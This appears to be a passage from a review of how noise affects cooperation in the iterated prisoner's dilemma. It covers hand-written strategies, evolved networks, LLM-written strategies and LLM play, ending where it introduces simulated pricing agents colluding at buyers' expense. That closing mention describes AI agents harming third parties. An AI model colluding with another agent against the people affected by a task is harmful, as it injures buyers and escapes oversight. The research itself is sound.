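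Both strategies nevertheless did well in evolutionary simulations, in which successful strategies spread through a population. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 model, which included random errors, generous tit-for-tat came out on top rather than tit-for-tat. In a 1993 paper in *Nature*, Nowak and Sigmund added mutation and a wider range of strategies and reported that win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful.

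Win-stay, lose-shift protects a population from defectors partly by exploiting players who always cooperate. After a single accidental defection against them, it keeps exploiting them, which stops them from spreading. Generous tit-for-tat never takes advantage of these players, so they can multiply until defectors arrive to exploit them. A strategy with a high cooperation rate in self-play can therefore still exploit anyone who doesn't fight back.

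### When the players remember different histories

The noise so far has changed the actions themselves, but perception noise changes only what a player sees. If the second tit-for-tat player mistakes a cooperation in round 101 for a defection, it retaliates in round 102, and the two start taking turns defecting as before. There is no direct loss, because nobody defected in round 101. Two players who always cooperate have a cooperation rate of 100 per cent however often they misread each other.

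| Strategy in self-play | 5% execution noise | 5% perception noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 95% | 100% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% |
| Grim trigger | 5% | 0% |

These figures apply if a player relies on the action it believes it saw. With the standard payoffs, the player could work out the opponent's real action from its own score, since a cooperating player gets 3 points if the opponent cooperated and 0 if the opponent defected. An experimenter who adds perception noise therefore has to hide the true payoffs or change them to match the false observation.

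The distinction matters most for strategies that make amends. Contrite tit-for-tat tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player who defects without justification falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing is justified in defecting against one in bad standing. After an isolated accidental defection, the player at fault accepts one retaliation without hitting back, and cooperation returns. In self-play at 5 per cent execution noise, the strategy cooperates in about 91 per cent of rounds.

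Contrition works only if both players agree on who was at fault. When a player retaliates for a defection that never happened, the other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too, and each considers its own defection justified. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found that contrite tit-for-tat was much better than tit-for-tat at recovering from execution errors when playing against itself, but was vulnerable to errors in perception. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same problem in conflicts between groups, where neither side will apologize because each thinks the other owes it an apology.

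Neither forgiveness nor win-stay, lose-shift depends on assigning blame. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, found that win-stay, lose-shift led to cooperation among players whose observations could differ and who were limited to very simple strategies with two internal states. Boyd and Mathew (2021) caution that although win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat sustain cooperation when perception errors are rare, nobody had shown that either does so when they are frequent.

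### Noisy tournaments and strategies designed for them

Self-play rates are a poor guide to how a strategy scores against a mix of other strategies, which researchers have usually measured with tournaments. For *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a noisy tournament to look for alternatives to tit-for-tat. Strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective, while tit-for-tat did rather poorly.

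Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift, using the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament and 1 per cent noise. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective when they had. Win-stay, lose-shift did poorly, and they judged it not robust. This need not contradict Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where win-stay, lose-shift could spread until it mostly met copies of itself, whereas in a tournament it has to play the other entries.

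Later designers tried to work out which defections were accidents. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) introduced DBS, a strategy that looks for fixed rules in the opponent's play, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. It ignores an occasional break in the pattern as possible noise, then plans several moves ahead using its model of the opponent. Omega tit-for-tat, another entrant from the same period, checks for the telltale pattern of alternating defections and cooperates twice to break it.

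Hutter's Longterm tit-for-tat, from *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, counts how often the opponent has defected after the player's own cooperations and forgives as long as the count is less than two standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. At 5 per cent noise, 100 cooperations should lead to about 5 such defections, and the strategy tolerates up to 9. After 10,000 cooperations, it tolerates 543, when about 500 would be expected from noise alone. A cheat could therefore add about 4 defections per 100 rounds early on without being punished, but fewer than 1 per 100 in the long run. The strategy requires the noise level, which a player can estimate by comparing the actions it chose with those executed.

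A strategy can do well in noisy tournaments and still fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. Hutter found that DBS was the strongest earlier strategy against the 239 opponents in a public strategy library at noise levels from 1 to 10 per cent. But two copies of DBS fail to keep cooperating with each other. Each learns that the other is forgiving and starts to exploit it. Each then faces an opponent that mostly defects, and the best reply is to keep defecting.

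Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, entered random selections from 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen noise levels. The overall ranking for noisy play depended on tournaments where noise changed more than half of all actions to the opposite of what the strategy prescribed. When Glynatsi and Knight looked only at noise levels below one half, different strategies ranked highest. A version of grim trigger had the fourth-best median rank, although a single accident permanently ends its cooperation. The tournaments did not include matches between copies of the same strategy.

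## Noise tests of trained neural networks

Harper and colleagues compared two small neural networks of the same design, one trained without noise and the other with 5 per cent execution noise. They found that the network trained without noise could still finish near the top of a large noisy tournament. Cohen and Holland, whose networks had only learned to predict moves, drew the opposite conclusion about how such systems cope with noise. A high rank in a noisy tournament doesn't show that a network still cooperates there.

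### Training for points

Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with 5 per cent noise. Fifty-three of the strategies made some choices at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds and used the standard payoffs. The strategies had no access to the match length or their opponent's name, and they carried nothing over between matches.

The evolutionary search selected networks only by their average payoff, not by whether they outscored their opponents. Losing a match 2.9 to 3.0 in points per round was therefore much better than winning one 1.2 to 1.0. The trained strategies generally cooperated and did not defect first. Harper and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because several of the training opponents retaliated harshly.

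Harper and colleagues also trained some strategies to take over a simulated population, rather than to score points. In this population, high scorers reproduce and their copies replace other members. Two of these strategies used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets copies recognise each other. Without noise, the two outscored about 136 and 138 of their 175 opponents, while the network trained for points outscored 43.

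Most of the training used an earlier version of the same strategy library, so the networks had already played against many of their tournament opponents. For the network trained without noise, the main change in the noisy tournament was the noise, which makes it a fairly clean test of noise.

### Payoffs with and without noise

The table gives the average payoff per round. For comparison, it includes a pair of finite state machines, which are not neural networks. Each machine has a fixed set of 16 internal states and uses its current state and the opponent's last action to choose its next action and next state.

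| Frozen strategy | No noise | 5% noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 | 0.502 |
| Network trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 | 0.330 |
| State machine trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 | 0.577 |
| State machine trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 | 0.404 |

Training with noise lowered the network's score by 0.048 points per round in the fixed setting and raised it by 0.124 in the noisy one. The state machines show the same pattern, with a drop of 0.033 and a gain of 0.140.

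With 50,000 repetitions, luck in the matches can't explain these differences, but luck in training still could. Harper and colleagues entered only one network of this size from each kind of training, and a second evolutionary run might have produced a better or worse one. Another network trained without noise fell even further, from 2.907 to 2.365. The similar result for the state machines also makes it less likely that the network's gain came from one lucky run.

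The network's score fell partly because of its own reactions and partly because its opponents also respond to accidental defections, including those that noise causes the network to make. DBS, the hand-written strategy that tries to tell accidental defections from intentional ones, had the highest score in the same tournament but still lost 0.284 points per round, so any strategy would probably have lost a good deal against these opponents. The comparison between the two networks avoids this problem because both faced the same opponents.

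### Rank and conduct

The network trained without noise ranked seventh by median score in the fixed setting and fourth in the noisy one. Its rank improved even though its payoff fell by half a point per round, because five of the six strategies ahead of it lost more. In individual noisy tournaments, its median rank was fifth and its worst was 31st. The number of opponents it outscored, out of 175, changed far more than its rank did.

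| Strategy | Rank, no noise | Rank, 5% noise | Matches won, no noise | Matches won, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without noise | 7 | 4 | 43 | 138 |
| Network trained with noise | 11 | 2 | 34 | 75 |
| Four-state machine trained without noise | 8 | 5 | 37 | 74 |
| DBS (hand-written) | 12 | 1 | 32 | 103 |
| Omega tit-for-tat (hand-written) | 15 | 8 | 35 | 132 |

With these payoffs, each extra defection puts a player 5 points ahead, so the player who defects more often always wins the match. Tit-for-tat never won a match without noise because it defects only in reply to a defection.

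Noise would have raised the number of wins even if no strategy had reacted to it. Two players tie if they both cooperate throughout a noiseless match. With noise, each defects by accident about ten times, and the one with more accidental defections wins. All the leading strategies won more matches in the noisy tournament, including those that Harper and colleagues had trained for noise.

But broken ties can't explain all 138 wins. If the 132 matches the network didn't win without noise had all been ties, and accidents had split them evenly, the network would have gained 66 wins, for a total of 109. Its actual total was 29 higher, which suggests that it chose to defect more often than many opponents did. The same calculation gives about 104 wins for the noise-trained network, which had only 75.

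The claim that the network defected more often under noise than without it is still an inference. Its wins compare it with its opponents, not with its own play without noise, and one extra defection is enough to win a match. Harper and colleagues list scores, wins and ranks in their tables, but not cooperation rates. They plotted cooperation rates under noise only for the three highest scorers, which include the noise-trained network but not the other one. These three never defected first and quickly learned to punish weaker strategies.

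Other strategies in the same noisy tournament also earned similar scores through very different behaviour. The four-state machine earned 2.393 points per round and won 74 matches. Spiteful tit-for-tat, a hand-written strategy that defects for ever once the opponent has defected twice in a row, earned 2.383 points per round. The two ranked only four places apart by score, but spiteful tit-for-tat won 155 matches, nearly as many as the 157 won by always defect.

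Less cooperative strategies can also do well with much less noise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament with its 63 original hand-written strategies and 1 per cent noise. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent, although flipping 1 per cent of actions would by itself have lowered it by only half a percentage point. The winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, less than the average. Tit-for-tat, which cooperated in 70 per cent, lost first place.

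Harper and colleagues also compared the scores of every pair of strategies. Without noise, many pairs earned 3 points per round, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation. At 5 per cent noise, this cluster of cooperating strategies broke up. Noise without any retaliation would have lowered their payoffs only to about 2.95, so the break-up suggests that many of them had started to retaliate.

### Why lookup tables adapted less well

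The highest scorer without noise was a lookup table, which stores one action for each combination of a few past moves. It earned 2.955 points per round without noise but finished outside the top 15 in the noisy tournament, where 15th place earned 2.341, so it must have lost at least 0.6 points per round, more than either network. Harper and colleagues think the last two rounds give too little information when there is noise, because the same few moves could be a probing defection, an apology or a retaliation.

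The lookup table and the networks use the same six moves, but the networks also use the round number and counts of both players' cooperations and defections. If an opponent has just defected after cooperating, and the other moves match, the lookup table responds the same way whether this was the opponent's second defection in 100 rounds or its fortieth, while a network can respond differently.

The advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than from using a neural network. The noise-trained state machine's score supports this explanation. The machine receives no counts, but its internal states can preserve information from many rounds back, and it scored nearly as well as the noise-trained network (2.515 against 2.534). Training with noise did not fully make up for a short memory. Harper and colleagues also used noise to train a short-memory lookup table that stores probabilities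 of cooperating instead of fixed actions, and it scored 2.371. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they used a different search method for that table.

The defection counts may also explain why the network trained without noise won so many noisy matches. In a noiseless match between cooperative players, both counts stay at zero. With 5 per cent noise, each rises to about ten over 200 rounds even if neither player chooses to defect. A network that had learned to treat a rising count as a sign of a hostile opponent would punish its partner more and more. Harper and colleagues did not test this, and their results do not rule out other explanations.

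They published the full set of response rates for one of their trained strategies. It is a rule based only on the previous round, not a neural network, and it was trained without noise. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 52 per cent of the time after only the opponent has defected, 12 per cent of the time after both have, and never after it alone has defected. In the fixed setting, this rule earned 2.901 points per round, close to the networks' scores.

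Because of that last response, when noise turns the rule's cooperation into a defection, the rule defects again in the next round. Two copies that start by cooperating would cooperate throughout a noiseless match, but at 5 per cent noise their long-run cooperation rate would be only 36 per cent, according to the Markov-chain calculation used earlier for win-stay, lose-shift. They would earn about 1.88 points per round, less than the 2.25 of two tit-for-tat players. Training for points against a varied field had produced a strategy that couldn't recover from its own mistakes against a copy of itself.

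### Different fields and noise levels

How much noise training lowers a strategy's score in noiseless play depends on the opponents. Knight and colleagues entered the same trained strategies in a noiseless tournament of 272 strategies, with five match lengths between 63 and 308 rounds. The network trained without noise came fourth with 2.784 points per round. It cooperated in 72 per cent of rounds, against about 63 per cent for the whole field. The noise-trained network finished outside the top 16, at least 0.049 points behind the network trained without noise. For the 16-state machines, noise training lowered the score by only 0.004 points, far less than in the 2017 tournament.

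Knight and colleagues repeated this tournament with noise, and hand-written programs from around 1980 did surprisingly well. The best of Axelrod's original entries came fifth at 1 per cent noise and third at 5 per cent. At most two trained strategies can have beaten it at 5 per cent, even though some strategies had been trained at that noise level.

Harper and colleagues tested only one noise level in detail, and results can change at others. They mention that DBS, the clear winner at 5 per cent with its default settings, did not win at 1 per cent. In the randomly assembled tournaments of Glynatsi and Knight, two of the networks trained without noise typically finished in the top 3 or 4 per cent of the field when there was no noise. When the noise level could be anything up to one half, neither was among the 15 best strategies, but always defect was. At levels close to one half, players can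 infer little about an opponent's choice from the action they see, so they gain little by responding to it, and the test is a poor measure of how well a strategy handles occasional accidents.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) looked separately at the roughly 1,150 tournaments with at most 10 per cent noise. DBS came top, with a median rank of first place. This median shows that DBS won at least half of the tournaments it entered, although the researchers interpret it as a win in every one. No single strategy did well across all their tournament types, which also included matches of uncertain length. They argue that strategies need training and testing against diverse opponents for the same reason that image classifiers need diverse pictures.

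### Networks that evolve together

Chong and Yao (2004), in *The impact of noise on iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that noise hindered the evolution of cooperation in a co-evolving population of neural networks. The networks in such a population play each other, so each network's opponents change as the population evolves, whereas Harper and colleagues' networks evolved against opponents that stayed the same. Chong and Yao's game also allowed several levels of cooperation between full cooperation and full defection.

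*Behavioral diversity, choices and noise in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2005), by the same two researchers, found that populations whose members behaved in more varied ways were more resistant to noise. How the strategies were encoded also had a significant effect, because some encodings generated more varied behaviour than others. The form of a strategy also affected how well Harper and colleagues' lookup tables and networks coped with noise, though the likely reason there was the information the strategies used.

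These populations evolved with noise, so the results don't show how networks that had learned to cooperate without noise would behave once it was added. The intermediate choices also make Chong and Yao's results hard to compare with cooperation rates from the two-choice game.

### Learning agents in 2026

Two more recent studies tested learning agents at a range of noise levels, but neither used neural networks, so their results serve only as comparisons. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, have "deep" reinforcement learning in their title, but the method they describe uses tables of estimated values and rules based on the last two rounds. In their simulated populations of 100 players, cooperation averaged 81 per cent at 2 per cent noise and held up until noise reached about 15 per cent, then collapsed.

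Some two-round rules forgive a single defection and retaliate only after two in a row. At 5 per cent noise, a cooperating opponent has a 1 in 400 chance of defecting by accident in both of two given successive rounds. At 15 per cent noise the chance is about 1 in 44, so these rules retaliate by mistake much more often.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) compared two kinds of agent that learn about their opponent during the match. One assumes the opponent intended every action. The other knows the noise level and estimates whether the opponent intended each action. Without noise, both kinds cooperated almost perfectly with their own kind. At 5 per cent noise, the agents that estimated intentions cooperated more, and at about 10 per cent the two kinds cooperated about equally. By 15 per cent, cooperation between the agents that estimated intentions had collapsed.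 Both players cooperated in only a quarter of rounds, compared with the 72 per cent expected if they had always chosen to cooperate. Cooperation between the simpler agents declined gradually as noise increased.

Cooperation collapsed because both agents were judging whether the other's defections were deliberate. In the simplest case, an agent should attribute a defection to noise if, before seeing it, the agent was more than 1 − ε confident that the opponent would choose to cooperate, where ε is the noise level. At 5 per cent noise, the threshold is 95 per cent. When one agent wrongly concludes that a defection was deliberate, it retaliates on purpose. The other then has good reason to trust it less, and each agent's distrust increases the other's.

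Planning ahead makes the problem worse, because the opponent has to stay cooperative for the whole planning period. If an agent puts the chance of the opponent staying cooperative at 90 per cent in each round, the chance over seven rounds is about 48 per cent. The same agents' cooperation did not collapse against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, at any noise level up to 25 per cent.

Against win-stay, lose-shift, mutual cooperation collapsed at every noise level above zero, but both kinds of agent kept high scores. They had learned to defect continually, which scores about as well against this strategy as mutual cooperation does, so the loss of cooperation barely showed in their scores.

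## Noise tests of language models

Researchers have mostly tested language models under noise indirectly, by asking a model to write a complete strategy, turning that strategy into a program, and adding noise to the program's matches. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* partly because earlier research had found that models choosing one action at a time failed to notice even an opponent that was copying their moves. Users can also inspect and test a program before relying on it.

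A model that chooses each action can reason about an accidental defection when it appears in the prompt's history, but a model that writes a strategy has to specify in advance how to respond to every defection. The finished program can't revise those responses, so it is a frozen strategy in the strictest sense, and researchers can run it for thousands of rounds with almost no compute. Its performance under noise is weak evidence of how the same model would play if it chose each move.

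### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They used three kinds of prompt. The default described the game directly, and the second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third described a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without game-theory terms, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. For each model and prompt, the researchers collected 25 strategies per attitude, and GPT-4o turned them all into code.

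The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy matches, each action had a 10 per cent chance of switching. The table gives the average payoff per round when two cooperative strategies by the same model met.

| Model and prompt | No noise | 10% noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 0.38 |
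| GPT-4o, real-world scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 | 0.13 |

With the default prompt, the two models' cooperative strategies earned almost the same payoff without noise but differed by more than half a point with it. If both players had always chosen to cooperate, the flipped actions alone would have lowered their payoff to 2.89. GPT-4o's strategies earned 2.62, close to the 2.60 that two win-stay, lose-shift players would earn. Claude's earned 2.07, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players, or two players tossing coins, would earn. These benchmarks are only a rough guide because they assume both players use the same strategy, whereas the models' programs played against different programs with the same attitude.

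Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's payoff of 2.07 that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. This estimate is slightly too high. At 10 per cent noise, the players' actions differ in at least 18 per cent of rounds, so with that payoff at most 42 per cent of rounds can end in mutual defection.

Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running scores, unlike GPT-4o's, and this may help explain the fall. After an accidental defection, the victim is 5 points behind until later payoffs offset the gap. A program that defects whenever it is behind would keep punishing one accident for many rounds. Willis and colleagues report the score comparisons but did not test whether they caused the losses.

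The real-world scenario raised Claude's payoff under noise to 2.51, which Willis and colleagues take as a sign that the model better understood that a hostile move might be an accident. But the same prompt lowered its noise-free payoff from 2.99 to 2.64. It also made the three attitudes hard to tell apart, since every pairing earned between 2.19 and 2.53 under noise.

The noisy and noiseless scores may not come from the same programs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reports rerunning the experiment with the same protocol and mentions separate "noise-aware" sets of strategies. If Willis and colleagues also had the models write new strategies for the noisy game, the table compares two sets of programs, and the fall in payoff measures how well each model planned for noise it was told about. One of their results fits this reading.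 Two of Claude's aggressive strategies written for the real-world scenario earned 1.64 without noise and 2.19 with it, a rise of 0.55, while accidental cooperation would raise the payoff of two constant defectors by only 0.29.

### Which attitude takes over a population

Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 players, each with one attitude. For every match, each player used a program drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. After all the players had played each other, the simulation picked one to copy, favoring high scorers, and replaced a random player with the copy. This repeated until all 12 players had the same attitude. If the attitudes scored equally well, the aggressive one would take over in one third of populations that began with four players of each attitude, and in two thirds of those that began with eight aggressive players.

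GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have long been superseded. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the simulations with four newer models, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, averaged over the three prompts.

| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, 10% noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
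| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 53% | 66% |
| If all attitudes scored equally | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Noise helped the aggressive attitude in every row of the table. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises aggression, because a defection might be an accident, which weakens the case for retaliating. A simpler explanation is that noise narrows the differences in score, so luck has more influence on which attitude takes over. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default strategies, a cooperative player facing a cooperative opponent earned 1.57 points per round more than an aggressive player without noise, but only 0.62 more with noise. Most of the noisy results are close to what equal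 scores would produce, and only one is clearly higher.

The label "cooperative" describes the attitude the researchers asked for, so strategies with that label can take over a population without the players cooperating. Under noise, a population made up entirely of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default cooperative strategies would earn only about 2.07 points per round.

Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to noise as the drop in how often the cooperative attitude takes over. The average drop was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The measure also leaves out the neutral attitude, whose strategies cooperate almost as much as the cooperative ones when there is no noise. If sensitivity is measured instead by the rise in aggressive takeovers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears more sensitive,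 with a rise of 17 points compared with 12 for the older model. There is therefore no good evidence that the newer model's strategies cope better with noise.

The rerun is a single-author preprint. It doesn't report payoffs under noise, so its strategies can't be compared with win-stay, lose-shift or tit-for-tat. Unlike in the original, each company's own model turned the strategies into code, so some of the differences between companies may come from coding rather than strategy.

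Willis and three colleagues have since studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They had models write 9,216 strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, and kept strategies with faulty reasoning as long as the code ran. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group, whereas the bias towards cooperation persisted in the rerun. The two studies differ in population size and in how successful strategies spread, and nobody has yet worked out which difference matters.

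### Models that choose each action

No published test appears to have randomly flipped a current language model's actions while it plays move by move. Such a test would be easy to run, since the experimenter would only have to enter the flipped action and its payoffs in the history shown to the model. The experimenter would also have to decide whether to mention the noise in the prompt. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a player who knows that the other sometimes makes mistakes has a reason to forgive a single defection.

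Results from older models can't fill this gap, because behaviour varies too much between versions even in fixed games. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Cooperation among Google's models rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time.

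Affonso reports how often models cooperated after an opponent's cooperation and after an opponent's defection, which gives some idea of what noise might do. After a defection, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3 per cent. If two players always cooperated after a cooperation and both forgave defections at one of these rates, the calculation used earlier for generous tit-for-tat gives long-run cooperation rates, at 5 per cent noise, of 64 per cent for the higher rate and 51 per cent for the lower, so even a little forgiveness would make a noticeable difference. The models were less cooperative than this assumes, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 93 per cent of the time after a cooperation and Gemini 3 Flash 84 per cent.

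Affonso calls the newer Gemini models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger. Tit-for-tat also never forgives a defection, but unlike grim trigger, it cooperates again once the opponent does. This difference matters a great deal under noise, but a rate that combines all rounds after a cooperation doesn't show it. The larger models also played only one trial against each scripted opponent, so their individual rates are imprecise.

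### Responses to a single defection

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, came closer to a noise test by forcing one betrayal during play. Two agents, both run by Gemini Pro, played a production game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each chose how much to produce, and higher total production lowered the profit on every unit. Their combined profit would be highest if they produced 3.75 units each, but if each maximized only its own profit, they would produce 5 each.

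By round 5, both agents had settled on producing 3.75 units each. In round 6, the researchers made the second agent produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the first agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, they cut the second agent's production to 2.5. The first agent went back to 3.75, even though the most profitable reply to 2.5 would have been 6.25.

The recovery followed a concession the researchers imposed, and the second agent gave up more than returning to cooperation required. The run doesn't show whether two models could recover without this help. Yao and colleagues illustrate only one run and don't say how often they repeated it. Part of the behaviour may also have come from the agents' instructions, since the prompt they print for cooperative play in another game tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

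Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested newer models many more times, but each test covered only one move. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. The table shows how often each copy cooperated after a round in which only one had defected.

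| Model | Did the defector apologise? | Defector cooperates | Victim cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 41% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting alone, so their behaviour with and without an apology can't be usefully compared. Both nearly always returned to cooperation after these defections, which gives a pair a good chance of recovering. Claude returned less reliably. It cooperated more often when it had apologised, but the apologies weren't randomly assigned, so it may have apologised in the cases where it was already more likely to cooperate.

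Gemini 3.1 Pro forgave 46 per cent of defections here, compared with 0.4 per cent in Affonso's games. The apologies could explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different payoffs and prompts. A low forgiveness rate in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model could not recover from accidents in another.

Models did not always cooperate after apologising. Mistral apologised even when it had cooperated and the other copy had defected. In all 30 such trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected. In a second experiment, models could offer compensation by taking on some of the other player's penalty. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini did this after defecting alone, both players then cooperated, but compensation from Claude or Mistral did not have the same result.

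These tests also differ from execution noise because the prompt told the model that it had chosen to defect. After an execution error, a model might know that it had intended to cooperate and could explain this to its partner. Each test ended after one further move, so it couldn't show whether the models would return to cooperation or begin a long series of retaliations.

### How a model can get stuck

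Das, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, suggest one way a few defections could end cooperation for good. They studied a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, in 30-round games against scripted opponents. The model was shown only the ten most recent rounds. As it wrote its reasoning, the researchers repeatedly measured its estimate of the opponent's strategy and whether it was about to cooperate.

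In almost half the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model's final answer misidentified its opponent's strategy. As mutual defections filled the history, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a player that always defects, and so it kept defecting. In 95 per cent of the rounds that ended with a wrong answer, the model had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier in its reasoning.

A model can keep defecting against a tit-for-tat opponent without reasoning badly. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history looks the same as it would against an opponent that always defects, and the model could tell them apart only by cooperating once and watching the reply. Das, Dube and colleagues did not flip any actions, but accidental defections could also start a run of mutual defection. Other models seem more willing to risk cooperating. *The Memory Curse* describes models such as Llama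 3.3 70B that use cooperative moves as signals to repair trust after early defections.

### Noise in messages

Language models can also exchange messages, which noise can garble. A garbled message can reduce cooperation only by changing how the recipient chooses to act, because it doesn't directly change anyone's action or payoff.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, compared several kinds of message in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. Pairs of agents exchanged ordinary English, lists of ten numbers they had written themselves, or nothing. In another condition, a program supplied the lists at random. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large, and prompts gave each one a cooperative or selfish personality.

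The agents' choices depended to some extent on the numbers that other agents had written, even though those numbers had no assigned meaning. The random numbers had no such effect in single-round games, and in ten-round games their apparent effect was no greater than chance would produce. The models therefore seem able to ignore at least this kind of meaningless message. Meaningful messages tended overall to lower cooperation in pairs with a selfish agent, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model.

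These random numbers replaced all communication. Buscemi and colleagues did not corrupt real messages, such as by changing a promise to cooperate into a threat to defect. Such an error would be harder to ignore because the recipient could not easily recognise it as noise.

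## Changing the opponents

Two agents can cooperate with each other and still fail to cooperate with other agents, even without noise. Suppose researchers train two pairs of agents separately in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first pair learns tit-for-tat. The second pair learns win-stay, lose-shift with an opening defection, so both its agents defect in round 1, earn 1 point each, switch, and cooperate from round 2 on. Both pairs look highly cooperative in a fixed setting. The table shows what happens if the researchers match one agent from each pair.

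| Round | Win-stay, lose-shift (opens with D) | Tit-for-tat | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 2 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 |

Round 4 is the same as round 1, so these three rounds repeat until the match ends. The agents never cooperate in the same round, and each averages 2 points per round instead of the 3 or nearly 3 it earned with its training partner.

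The opening defection is harmless when both agents respond to mutual defection by cooperating. It is a partner-specific convention, a pattern of play that works only because both partners have learned it. Agents that learn by trial and error adapt to each other, so chance events early in training can influence which convention they settle on. A partner from another training run can then lead an agent into sequences of moves that it rarely encountered in its own training.

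### The re-pairing test

To test for such conventions, researchers train many pairs of agents separately on the same game with the same learning method, varying only the random numbers behind each pair's exploration. They then freeze the agents, so that no new convention can form during the test, and compare how well each agent does with its training partner and with an agent from another pair. Because the new partner had the same kind of training, a drop in cooperation probably means that the two agents learned different conventions.

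When two agents that haven't played each other before fail to cooperate, the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Researchers can find out more by pairing each agent with opponents that follow known rules. A match against tit-for-tat tests whether the agent can keep up cooperation with a partner that reciprocates, and a match against always-cooperate tests whether it exploits a partner that never retaliates. Against always-defect, a low cooperation rate is the sensible response.

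### Cooperation between sellers

Economists have run this test in simulated markets where two sellers repeatedly set prices. Each seller can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. Economists call this cooperation at the buyers' expense collusion.

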